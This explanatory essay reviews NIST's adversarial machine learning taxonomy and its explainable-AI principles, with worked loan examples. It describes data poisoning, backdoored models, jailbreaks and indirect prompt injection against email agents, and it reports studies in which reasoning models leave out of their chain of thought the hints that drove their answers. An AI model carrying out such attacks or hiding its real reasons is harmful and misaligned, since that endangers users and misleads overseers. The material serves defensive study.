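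Some attacks target training data. Publishers often distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, so anyone who gains control of an address can change what the next developer downloads. Oprea and Vassilev cite research in which poisoning 0.001% of a web-scale dataset caused failures the attacker had chosen. The standard precaution is for the publisher to list a cryptographic fingerprint of each item, which the developer checks after downloading. This catches substitutions made after publication, but not material that was already poisoned when the publisher collected it.

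Attackers can also target the model itself. An attacker can offer a free model with a backdoor, and researchers have found backdoors that survive both further training by the company that adopts the model and additional safety training. Users cannot read billions of parameters line by line as they can open-source code. Proposed remedies include looking inside the network for the features that represent the backdoor and watching for triggers while the model runs. The 2024 edition also covered model files that run hidden code when someone opens them. NIST left that subsection out in 2025, when it limited the class to attacks that exploit how models learn from data.

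The 2025 edition gives attacks identifiers, such as NISTAML.018 for prompt injection, to make it easier to refer to a particular attack. In June 2025, NIST announced that the page with the first part of the index of these identifiers contains an error, which it would correct in a future version.

### Attacks through the prompt

In the 2024 edition, a direct prompt injection was any text that a user enters to alter a language model's behaviour. That was too broad, because every instruction alters the model's behaviour. Oprea and Vassilev replaced it in 2025 with "direct prompting attack", in which the attacker is the system's main user. They kept "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user's text competes with instructions that deserve more trust, such as the system prompt, in which a developer describes the model's job. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions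 on a model's output. The new terms are clearer, but in the same edition's discussion of defences, "direct prompt injection" still refers to all direct prompting attacks.

Many jailbreaks work because of two weaknesses in training. First, developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. Second, a model learns to understand far more languages and writing styles than appear in its safety training, so it may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. Inputs found by studying a model with public parameters sometimes work on models the attacker can only query. The same transferability made black-box attacks on image classifiers possible.

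Direct prompting can also expose information. In the 2024 edition, Oprea and Vassilev reported that a small set of fixed queries had recovered more than 60% of hidden prompts "across all model and dataset pairs". The 2025 edition limits this to "certain" pairs. It also limits another figure, a rate above 8% for revealing email addresses, to certain models. Both corrections were sensible because the original wording made results from particular experiments look like properties of language models in general.

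An indirect prompt injection comes from someone other than the user. The attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or document that the system will later read. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. If $s$ is the developer's system prompt, $u$ the user's request and $d$ the retrieved document, the model calculates

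$$p_\theta(t \mid s, u, d),$$

where $t$ is the next token and the three texts form a single stream. Developers can put markers around $d$, or train the model to give it less authority, but the formula contains no rule that $d$ may supply facts and may not give orders. Oprea and Vassilev compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database treats text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. A language model has no equivalent separation.

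The user is often the victim of these attacks, which the three older goals cover quite well. Suppose an assistant can read a person's email and send messages. An instruction hidden in an incoming email could make the assistant forward private correspondence (a privacy compromise), give a false summary (an integrity violation) or stop using its search tool (an availability breakdown). Researchers have shown that such an instruction could also spread by making each infected assistant email the user's contacts.

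### Misuse and the missing victim

The categories of availability, integrity and privacy cover misuse much less well. Suppose a paying customer gets a chatbot to write scam emails that its developer trained it to refuse to write. The service is still available to everyone, no private data has leaked, and the emails are exactly what the customer asked for. The victims are the recipients, who may never have used the chatbot. Because the customer has an account, they are also not an "adversary" in NIST's older cybersecurity vocabulary.

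NIST's first solution was to add a fourth goal, "abuse", which meant repurposing a generative system to serve the attacker's own objectives. Almost any attack fits that definition, so the 2024 edition by Oprea and Vassilev put false summaries under both integrity and abuse. It also classified as abuse an experiment in which researchers made Microsoft's Bing Chat deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, although a false answer to a user's question is clearly a failure of integrity.

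The 2025 edition replaced the abuse category with a narrower one, "misuse enablement", in which an attacker deliberately gets around technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use, for example to prevent harm to others. False summaries and self-spreading emails now come under integrity. Maia Hamin and Xander Davies, who co-wrote this edition, worked at the US and UK government institutes that evaluate advanced AI. NIST was also drafting separate guidance for developers on misuse.

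A separate category for misuse is useful because it identifies the victim, and the remedy depends on who that is. Suspending the account of someone who jailbreaks a chatbot may protect other people, but suspending a user whose assistant read a malicious email punishes the victim. Misuse could arguably have been classed as an integrity violation, which Oprea and Vassilev define as making a system "misperform against its intended objectives", since refusing to write scams is one of the developer's objectives.

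The new definition also has a gap, because it depends on restrictions rather than harm. If a developer releases a model with no restrictions, a person who uses it to write scams circumvents nothing, so there is no attack to classify. A customer who gets a shop's chatbot to write a harmless poem, however, may have circumvented a restriction. NIST accepted this to avoid deciding which uses are harmful. The same techniques defeat many restrictions, so NIST can describe the techniques and leave that decision to developers. This is reasonable for a security vocabulary, but a count of "misuse" incidents would therefore be a poor measure of how much damage a model had done.

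Instead of using prompts to get around a model's refusals, an attacker may be able to remove them by retraining the model, if its parameters are public or the developer sells further training as a service. The 2025 edition calls this fine-tuning circumvention, but its index lists only prompt injection under misuse.

### What the defences can and cannot do

Oprea and Vassilev were more candid about defences than the 2019 draft. In March 2023, they wrote that researchers publish defences tested against weak attacks, stronger attacks then break them, and the process "appears to iterate in perpetuity". By 2025, they were recommending that researchers try to break their own defences before publishing them.

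For some classifiers, a defender can do better than testing and prove a limited guarantee. A classifier $g$ is certifiably robust around an input $x$, within a radius $r$, if

$$g(x + \delta) = g(x) \quad \text{for every change } \delta \text{ with } \lVert \delta \rVert \le r.$$

The three-reading stop-sign classifier from the previous section has this property for any $r$ below 0.1, because no change to its readings smaller than 0.1 can make the score negative. The guarantee is harder to apply to a chatbot. A jailbreak does not have to resemble any particular harmless prompt, so there is no obvious $x$ from which to measure the radius.

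Detecting attacks is also difficult. Oprea and Vassilev cite a proof by the computer scientist Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly. Given unlimited computing time, a detector that works for input changes up to a given size can be turned into a classifier that is robust to changes up to half that size. Many companies now use a second language model to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. This can stop attacks that the first model misses, but attackers can target the screening model too, and it may fail on the same inputs.

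Other defences also have drawbacks. Paraphrasing a user's prompt before the model processes it may disrupt an attack, but it can also make the answer worse. Running several altered copies of a prompt and combining the results multiplies the computation required. Developers can try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned information.

Defences also have theoretical limits. One result cited in the 2025 edition shows that if a model retains any probability, however small, of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. Another result shows that no model-based filter can block every impermissible output. In his 2024 talk, Vassilev concluded from such results that security is "intractable in the existing AI paradigm".

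That conclusion is too strong for most practical purposes. A proof that a harmful prompt exists does not make it easy to find, and security often depends on making attacks difficult. Oprea and Vassilev acknowledge this when they defend testing before release, which can make an attack require more resources than many attackers have. Their comparison with cryptography also slightly overstates AI's disadvantage. They write that modern cryptography often relies on "information-theoretic" security, which holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Most everyday encryption has no such proof and relies on problems that experts believe are too hard to solve in practice. AI's actual disadvantage is that defences for language models have often failed soon after publication, whereas the best-known ciphers have survived decades of attack.

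Two defences can be hard to compare. One might give 95% accuracy on ordinary inputs and 40% under attack, while another gives 90% and 50%. Neither is better on both measures, so the choice depends on how often the system will face attacks. Studies also use different assumptions and methods, so many of their results can't be compared.

This led NIST to its most useful advice, which is not to rely on the model's own defences. System designers should assume that a model exposed to malicious people can produce malicious output, and limit what that output can do. For example, a jailbroken model cannot leak a payroll database it has no access to. The 2019 draft had no defence of this kind, because nearly all of its methods were meant to make the model or its data harder to attack.

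### Agents

The advice matters most for agents. Oprea and Vassilev define an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on its output (for instance, by calling another program), and feeds the result into the next prompt. An agent booking a trip might search the web, read several pages, fill in a form and read the reply. Any page it reads could contain an indirect prompt injection that lets an attacker control the agent's tools. A successful attack may run the attacker's code or send private data out of the system, whereas the same attack on a simple chatbot would only produce a bad answer.

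A low failure rate is less reassuring for an agent that reads a great deal. If each malicious document has an independent chance $q$ of taking control, the chance that at least one of $n$ documents succeeds is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With $q$ at 1% and 100 such documents, this is about 63%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a defence that stops one copy of an instruction will probably stop an identical copy. But an attacker can vary the wording and learn from failures. Evaluations that try each attack once can therefore make an agent look safer than it is. The 2025 edition warns that current tests may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can achieve.

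NIST gave agents only two paragraphs in that edition, with no success rates, and said research on their security was in its early stages. It did point to tools for measuring the problem, including AgentDojo and AgentHarm. AgentDojo measures indirect injection by testing whether malicious data returned by an agent's tools can make the agent carry out the attacker's task. AgentHarm measures misuse, where a user tries to get an agent to do something harmful. Because the tests cover different attacks, a good score on one is little evidence of how an agent would do on the other.

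To defend against indirect injection, Oprea and Vassilev suggest dividing the work among models with different permissions. One model could read incoming email but not act, while another could send messages without seeing the original text of any email. The second model still needs some information from the first, which an attacker may be able to corrupt. The designer can reduce this risk by letting through only certain kinds of information, such as a date or a choice from a fixed list. An assistant built this way could safely accept a meeting time from a stranger's email, but it would be much less useful for answering a long letter.

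## The four principles of explainable AI

NIST's reports on attacks deal with people who want a system to fail. Its work on explanation is about the people affected by a system that runs normally, such as someone whose bank uses a model to refuse her a loan. American law already gives her some right to know why. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Regulation B, under which a lender must disclose the "principal reasons" for a refusal and accurately describe the factors it scored. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tried to set out what a good explanation from any AI system would need. Their report, NISTIR 8312, has four principles:

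- Explanation: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the people it is meant for can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its developers designed it for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

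The first principle requires only that an explanation exist, even if it is false or unintelligible. The second and third principles set standards for its quality. Phillips and colleagues describe the fourth, knowledge limits, as another property of explanations, but that doesn't quite fit, because it concerns whether the system should have given an answer at all. Their definition says a system must not operate outside its limits, while their conclusion says it only has to express them. Software that warned that a loan application was outside its limits, then refused the loan anyway, would satisfy the conclusion's version but not the definition.

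### One refused loan

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula

$$s = 1.6 + 0.05\,I - 0.08\,D - 0.4\,M,$$

where $I$ is yearly income in thousands of dollars, $D$ is the percentage of income that goes on debt payments, and $M$ is the number of payments missed in the past year. The lender approves anyone who scores 0 or more. One applicant earns $40,000, spends half of it on debt and has missed one payment. Her score is $1.6 + 2 - 4 - 0.4 = -0.8$, so the lender refuses her. It could reply in several ways.

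| Reply | Explanation | Meaningful | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We have refused your application." | No | Nothing to judge | Nothing to judge |
| The formula, with her score | Yes | Only if she can follow the algebra | Yes |
| "You have not been in your job long enough." | Yes | Yes | No, because the formula ignores jobs |
| "Debt payments take half your income. At 40%, we would have approved the loan." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

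The reply about her job is the worst of these, because she has no reason to doubt it and may spend a year acting on it. Explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgment was right. If she would have repaid the loan, the refusal was a mistake, but the reply about her debt still accurately describes how the lender reached its decision.

Suppose the lender built its formula from the records of salaried employees, and the software estimates yearly income from the last three months of bank deposits. The applicant is a farmer who gets most of her money after the harvest, and she applies in spring. The reply about her debt is clear and correctly describes the calculation. But the software should not have scored her, and under the fourth principle it would have passed her application to a loan officer.

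### Two ways to reach a knowledge limit

Phillips and colleagues illustrate this principle with a program that identifies species of birds. A picture of an apple is outside the program's domain, so the program should answer that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is very blurry, the program's confidence in its best guess may fall below a set threshold. It should then answer that it found a bird but that the image is too poor to identify the species.

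The apple is harder to deal with than the blurry bird. A standard classifier turns its scores into probabilities with the formula given earlier for defensive distillation, at a temperature of 1. The probabilities always add up to 1, so they have to be divided among the bird species even when the photograph shows fruit. They also depend only on the differences between the scores. Suppose the program can identify three species, and a sharp photograph of a cardinal gets scores of 12, 9 and 9. A red apple looks much less like any of the birds and gets 2, −1 and −1. The differences are the same, so the program labels both photographs "cardinal" with a probability of 91%.

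A threshold of 80% would therefore accept the apple. The developer needs a separate check that the input belongs to the domain, such as a detector that looks for a bird first. The loan needs such a check too, because nothing about the farmer's score of −0.8 distinguishes it from an employee's.

### Purpose, style and dialogue

Whether an explanation is meaningful depends on who wants it and why, which Phillips and colleagues call its purpose. A developer may need every weight in the formula to find a bug, while a regulator may want to know whether the lender uses a factor the law forbids. NIST pointed out when it announced the draft that even a successful applicant might want reasons, so that she can keep her good credit rating.

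Style is how the system delivers the explanation, and it has three elements: level of detail, format and degree of interaction. The level of detail can range from a one-line alert to a full technical report. The format can be a chart, text, speech or a siren to alert people who are not paying attention. Interaction can be declarative, one-way or two-way. A refusal letter is "declarative" because the applicant can't ask further questions. In a one-way interaction, she chooses the question, for instance by selecting which factors to plot. In a two-way interaction, the system can also ask her questions or suggest others she might want to ask.

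Adding detail can make an explanation more accurate but harder to understand. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a National Weather Service alert, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" Almost anyone can understand it quickly, but it leaves out why forecasters issued the warning, so it might score poorly on some measures of accuracy. They therefore let those measures vary with the audience and purpose.

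That is sensible for a tornado, since the missing detail would not change what anyone should do, but it is riskier for a loan. "Your debt payments are too high" is short and true, but if the applicant cuts them from 50% to 45% of her income and reapplies, she will score −0.4 and the lender will refuse her again. A useful test of a simplification is whether the missing detail would change what the recipient does next. Phillips and colleagues come close to this test when they quote the researcher Adrian Weller, who wrote that a faithful explanation does not hide "important details", but they do not include the test in the principle.

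*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2021, says that, to NIST's knowledge, two-way interactions "do not yet exist", and leaves them to future research. OpenAI released ChatGPT 14 months later, and such dialogue is now ordinary. Conversational models can ask an applicant what she wants to know, answer follow-up questions and rephrase anything she finds confusing, which makes it much easier to produce meaningful explanations.

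It does far less for explanation accuracy. Suppose the applicant asks the lender's chatbot whether closing a credit card would help. A chatbot that can run the formula can check, but one without access to it may well produce a fluent answer anyway, because a language model generates likely text. A chatbot's explanation of its own output has a similar problem, since the explanation is also generated text and need not match the computation that produced the output.

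### What explanations can give away

Unlike the draft, the final report has a section on the risks of explanations, including the risk that they expose trade secrets. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) had asked NIST to weigh the interest in an explanation against security and intellectual property, and suggested that companies might sometimes explain a system to a few experts or regulators instead of the public. Phillips and colleagues warned that several explanations, which a two-way interaction could produce, could together reveal what a single one would not. They asked how many explanations a user would need to understand the system but did not give a number.

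If a lender tells each applicant it refuses the highest level of debt payments it would have accepted, three applicants can reconstruct its whole loan formula by comparing letters. They need to know only which factors the formula uses and that it is linear. The first applicant's limit is 40% of income. Someone with the same income and no missed payments has a limit of 45%, so a missed payment lowers the limit by 5 percentage points. A third person, who earns $56,000 and has missed no payments, has a limit of 55%, so every extra $1,000 of income raises the limit by 0.625 points.

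Researchers call this kind of explanation a counterfactual. Phillips and colleagues write that counterfactuals can protect intellectual property because they do not necessarily reveal a system's inner workings. Several letters together give much less protection than one. A neural network would be much harder to copy, but Burt and Hall (2020), in *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper*, thought that stealing models and data through explanations was a more realistic threat than attacks on the explanations themselves. They worked at BNH.AI, the firm that later helped NIST write its report on bias.

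Inaccurate explanations can also do harm. A forensic examiner comparing two faces may use an algorithm's account of which features matter, and could make a wrong decision if that account is inaccurate. Phillips and colleagues advise companies to consider who will receive an explanation, since outside customers pose different risks from the company's own developers. But a lender can't use secrecy to avoid giving reasons for refusing credit, because Regulation B requires them.

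### What changed after the draft

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) had made stronger demands in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)*. NIST lists more than 50 sets of comments on that draft, including some from Google, Microsoft and Bank of America, and held a workshop before publishing the final text.

In the draft, the first principle "obligates" systems to supply reasons for all their outputs. The Chamber and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, thought that verb too strong. ITI (2020) gave the example of an app that turns a profile picture into a Renaissance portrait, which probably needs no explanation. NIST removed the verb and acknowledged that some systems may not need to explain anything.

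They also loosened the principle itself. A system now satisfies it by containing evidence about its "outputs and/or processes", and "processes" include documentation and information about the data developers used. A lender could meet this requirement by keeping an accessible file on how it built its formula, without giving any applicant a reason. This change went further than the objection required, because the final principles apply only to systems that are intended or required to be explainable, which already exempts the portrait app.

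The draft also divided explanations into five categories, including "user benefit" and "societal acceptance". Burt and Hall and the Chamber objected that these were reasons for wanting an explanation, not types of explanation. Burt and Hall added that a standard technique for showing how much each factor contributed to a decision would fit all five. The final version replaced the categories with purpose and style, which is a clear improvement, but its abstract still refers to five categories. Its introduction also still lists "bias" among the properties that characterize trust in AI, although Clark (2020), of the company Monitaur, had pointed out that a lack of bias would make more sense.

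The most fundamental criticism came from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin (2020) objected that the draft assumed a black box, meaning a model too complex for people to follow, and then looked for ways to explain it. She wanted developers to start with a model that people can read directly, like the loan formula. She wrote that a second model that imitates a black box approximates it but does not explain it. Her example was COMPAS, a program that courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin argued that this inference was invalid because COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and need not use the same variables as the approximation.

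The draft had also reported that Rudin considered deep neural networks inherently black boxes, unsuitable for high-stakes decisions. She replied that her papers recommended interpretable neural networks for images, and she supplied a correction. The final report adopted much of it almost word for word, but not her starting point, the question of whether a black box is needed. The four principles indirectly favour readable models, since such a model is its own accurate explanation, but a lender could follow them without asking that question. Rudin held that complex models do not help with data like income and debt.

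Two groups disagreed about the scope of the knowledge limits principle. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2020), which campaigns for civil rights online, wanted it to cover whether a tool suits its purpose. A hiring program might receive the kind of data it was built for and still judge candidates on factors irrelevant to the job. The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a think tank, wanted to narrow the principle. It argued that developers can't foresee every harmful use, and that only the operator, such as a border agency, can verify that a system is working under the right conditions.

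Both were partly right. Software can often detect a blurry photograph, and an operator may have no other way to find out how confident the model was. But if a landlord uses the loan formula to choose tenants, every input may look normal, so someone outside the system has to notice the misuse. The final principle's wording covers this case, because the formula was not designed for choosing tenants, but both of the report's examples involve bad inputs.

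Burt and Hall asked NIST to recommend ways to measure explanation accuracy, because lenders had told them they feared spending millions of dollars on an explanation technique that regulators would then reject. The final report surveys existing tests but does not endorse any of them.

### Explainability and interpretability

David Broniatowski co-wrote NISTIR 8312, but five months before its final version was published, he argued in NISTIR 8367 that people were confusing explanation with interpretation. In his terms, an explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation is what the output means for a person's decision. When a car's check-engine light comes on, the explanation might be that its computer detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

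Broniatowski based the distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of how people store information. According to the theory, people form several mental representations at once, from exact details to a rough "gist", and prefer to decide using the roughest one that still separates their options. The gist a person forms depends on their background knowledge. For example, a novice would rank a program that answers a yes-or-no question correctly 26.7% of the time below a coin toss, but a computer scientist would realise that reversing every answer makes it right 73.3% of the time.

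If Broniatowski is right, some of the conflict between accuracy and intelligibility comes from using one message for two purposes. A lender could give the applicant an interpretation ("reduce your debt payments to 40% of your income") and give an auditor the formula. The "meaningful" principle applies mostly to the interpretation, and explanation accuracy mostly to the formula.

An interpretation, however, includes value judgments. In another of Broniatowski's examples, a model gives a patient with a sore throat a 5 to 10% chance of having a bacterial infection. An explanation would list the symptoms and their weights. From the interpretation, the doctor learns that the likelihood of antibiotics helping is "virtually nil", that they could have unpleasant side effects, and that unnecessary use could harm other people by promoting resistance. Someone has decided that 5 to 10% is close enough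 to nil, and Broniatowski accepts that an expert might prescribe the drugs anyway to be safe. Checking whether a system's description of its own mechanism is correct would not reveal a slanted interpretation.

The terms "explainability" and "interpretability" never acquired agreed definitions. Clark had asked NIST to list interpretability as a separate property, but he defined it as the ability to find out how a model works, which is close to what Broniatowski calls explainability. Rudin uses "interpretable" for models that people can read directly. In NISTIR 8312, Phillips and colleagues briefly mention Broniatowski's distinction in their literature review but do not use it in the principles. In *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (2025), Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues wrote that people still often conflate the two, and set out to develop psychological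 tests to measure each.

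## How to test whether an explanation is true and understood

A lender that scores applicants with a short formula can prove its explanation is accurate by showing the formula. Most systems that people want explained are far harder to read, so researchers have developed software to generate explanations and tests to check them. Phillips and colleagues survey both in NISTIR 8312.

### How explanation software works

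Phillips and colleagues call models "self-interpretable" if people can read them directly, such as the loan formula or a small decision tree. A post-hoc explanation comes from separate software that examines a finished model, often just by sending it inputs and recording the outputs. The explanation can be global, describing the whole model, or local, describing one decision.

LIME is a widely used local method. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network. LIME makes many altered copies of the refused application, runs them through the network, fits a simple model to the results and presents that model's weights as the reasons for the refusal. The simple model only has to match the network near this one application, so its weights may be wrong for the next applicant. For a photograph, LIME makes the altered copies by blacking out random patches.

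SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Suppose a model's output is 0.2 with neither of two features, 0.5 with only A, 0.4 with only B and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it joins B. B adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it joins A. Each feature's credit is its average over the two orders:

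$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.5-0.2)+(0.9-0.4)\big] = 0.4, \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.4-0.2)+(0.9-0.5)\big] = 0.3.$$

The credits add up to 0.7, the rise from 0.2 to 0.9. Of that rise, 0.2 appears only when both features are present, and the method splits it equally between them. A's credit of 0.4 does not predict the effect of removing A, which would lower the output by 0.5. With more features, the method averages each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the credits.

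The loan formula cannot run with the income left blank, so SHAP calculates a score "without" a feature by substituting a default value. The refused applicant from the previous section earns $40,000, spends half of it on debt and has missed one payment. She scores 2.5 points lower than someone who earns $50,000, spends 30% on debt and has missed no payments, and debt accounts for 1.6 of those points. If she is instead compared with someone who also spends half their income on debt, her debt accounts for none of the difference. Both calculations are correct, so a Shapley explanation means little unless it includes the default.

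Counterfactuals involve a similar choice. The lender could tell her that it would have approved the loan if her debt payments had been 40% of her income. It would also have approved the loan if she had earned $56,000, or if she had missed no payments and spent 45% of her income on debt. Software that looks for the smallest change needs a rule for how many dollars of income are equivalent to one percentage point of debt.

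### Rudin's objection and the reply

In her comments on NIST's draft, Cynthia Rudin repeated the case she had made in her 2019 article, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. Her rule, as Phillips and colleagues summarise it, is that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without proving that no readable model is equally accurate. One argument for the rule is that if a readable imitation matched the lender's network on every application, the lender could use the imitation and discard the network. If it doesn't match, some applicants will get false reasons, and they won't be able to tell from the explanation that the reasons are false.

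Whether readable models are less accurate, which is the usual objection to them, depends on the data. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) claims only that models which are easier to understand sometimes predict less well. Rudin denies only that this has to happen, so the two positions are compatible. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) cites six studies as evidence that simple models can be as accurate as black boxes. Rudin is probably right about tables of incomes and debts. But nobody has a readable formula that can do what a large language model does, so anyone explaining such a model has to do it after the fact.

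Her burden of proof also seems too heavy, because failing to find a good readable model does not prove that none exists. A regulator could more reasonably ask the lender to show that it looked for one.

### Testing whether an explanation is accurate

One test counts how often a simple model built to imitate a black box gives the same output. Agreement is weak evidence that both base their outputs on the same factors. If every applicant with high debt also had a low income, an imitation that used only income could predict the decisions of a lender that looked only at debt.

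Researchers developed many other tests for saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to the classification. In a deletion test, they remove pixels from most to least important according to the map, and measure how quickly the classifier's score for its original label falls. A fast fall is evidence that the map is accurate. However, an image with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

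Other researchers avoid this problem by removing the important pixels and retraining the model before measuring its accuracy. But they are then testing a different model. Suppose the original classifier recognised stop signs only by their colour. A saliency map that showed this would be correct, but a retrained model could learn to use the shape instead and do just as well, which would make the map look wrong.

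Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the learned parameters of several trained networks with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output and working backwards. For Inception v3, which classifies photographs, they show 17 steps, the last of which leaves no learned parameters. At each step they drew the map again and compared it with the original, using measures such as rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if they are unrelated.

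A second test used a network trained on shuffled labels, so it could only memorise its training examples. It got more than 95% of them right but did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains what a network has learned about digits should look very different for a network that has learned nothing about them.

Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which attackers also use in the fast gradient sign method, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. In the first test, their maps barely changed however much of the network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any trained model. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input had mixed results. The shape of a bird remained visible in their maps after several steps, although the rank correlation that accounted for positive and negative signs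 fell to zero almost at once. Someone judging these maps by eye could easily have trusted them even though randomization had ruined the network.

The failures are not quite conclusive, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. When an image contains a single object, an accurate map and an edge detector may both highlight it. When the researchers used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. Passing shows that a map responds to the model, but not that it identifies the right pixels. The test is still a useful first check, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of image classifier.

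Developers can also deceive explanation tools, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence when the model's owner has something to hide.

### Testing whether people understand

Phillips and colleagues describe several ways to test whether an explanation is meaningful. Researchers can ask people to rate it, or time them on a task with and without it. They can also ask people to predict the model's output for a new input, or to say how the output would change if the input did. Prediction is the more demanding test of understanding, because people can like an explanation without understanding it.

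Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested prediction and two other outcomes in four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Four groups had help from a model that used either two or all eight of an apartment's features, with its formula either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. The two-feature and eight-feature models were about equally accurate and gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so the first four groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

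For each of 12 apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual because they had only one bedroom each but two and three bathrooms, respectively. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its predictions for them were much too high.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments. The model's price for the apartment with three bathrooms was too high, and people who could see a formula stayed closer to that price than people who could not, so transparency made them worse at catching the mistake. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, had the same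 result.

In later experiments, the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, so the formula had probably distracted people from the apartment itself. People who could see a formula also corrected the model's mistakes better if they had made their own estimates before seeing it. A lender could therefore ask its loan officers to judge an application before they look at the score. But professionals may behave differently from people doing a small online task, and the three-bathroom apartment was invented, so it had no true price.

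NISTIR 8312 mentions this study but summarises it badly. Phillips and colleagues say participants could predict a less transparent model better than a more transparent one, perhaps because of information overload. That is true only of the eight-feature formula, since the two-feature formula was the easiest to predict. Their summary also omits the result about mistakes, which matters more to anyone who relies on human reviewers to catch a model's errors. That result is also a problem for Rudin's approach, because a readable model still needs readers who notice when it is wrong.

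### How well people explain themselves

NISTIR 8312 also examines whether people satisfy the four principles when they explain their own decisions, and concludes that they mostly do not. One of the experiments it cites is *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), in which Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked supermarket shoppers to taste two jams and choose the one they preferred. The researchers then secretly swapped the jams before asking the shoppers to taste their choice again and explain it. Shoppers missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for liking the jam they had just rejected, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

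Phillips and colleagues also found that people are often wrong about which facial features they use to recognise someone, and that having to put a judgment into words can make it worse. People are somewhat better at judging their knowledge limits. Most are poor at estimating their ability relative to others, but their confidence in a particular answer predicts whether it is correct better than chance does.

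A loan officer may invent reasons for a decision afterwards, so a bank that replaces the officer with a model may not be giving up honest reasons. But this is a poor excuse for an inaccurate explanation from software, which is much easier to test. An auditor can submit the same application to the model a thousand times, changing one number each time, but this wouldn't work on a loan officer, who would remember the first application.

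### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models now write a "chain of thought" before they answer. This text looks like a detailed explanation, and researchers call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, the property NIST calls explanation accuracy. They can test it much as they would a saliency map, by changing something that affects the output and checking whether the explanation changes too.

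The 2025 Anthropic study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours one option. If a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, their chains of thought mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

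Young repeated the test on 12 models with public parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended little on model size and more on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

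These higher figures are weak evidence of progress. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 39% to 74.8% between the two studies, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Even within Young's study, the rate depended on the scoring method. For hints about a professor's opinion, it was 53.9% when a language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint, and 97.3% when any matching phrase counted.

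With a rough keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, which may be too strong, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. But people who read only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is a model arguing for "yes" on two questions that cannot both have that answer. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

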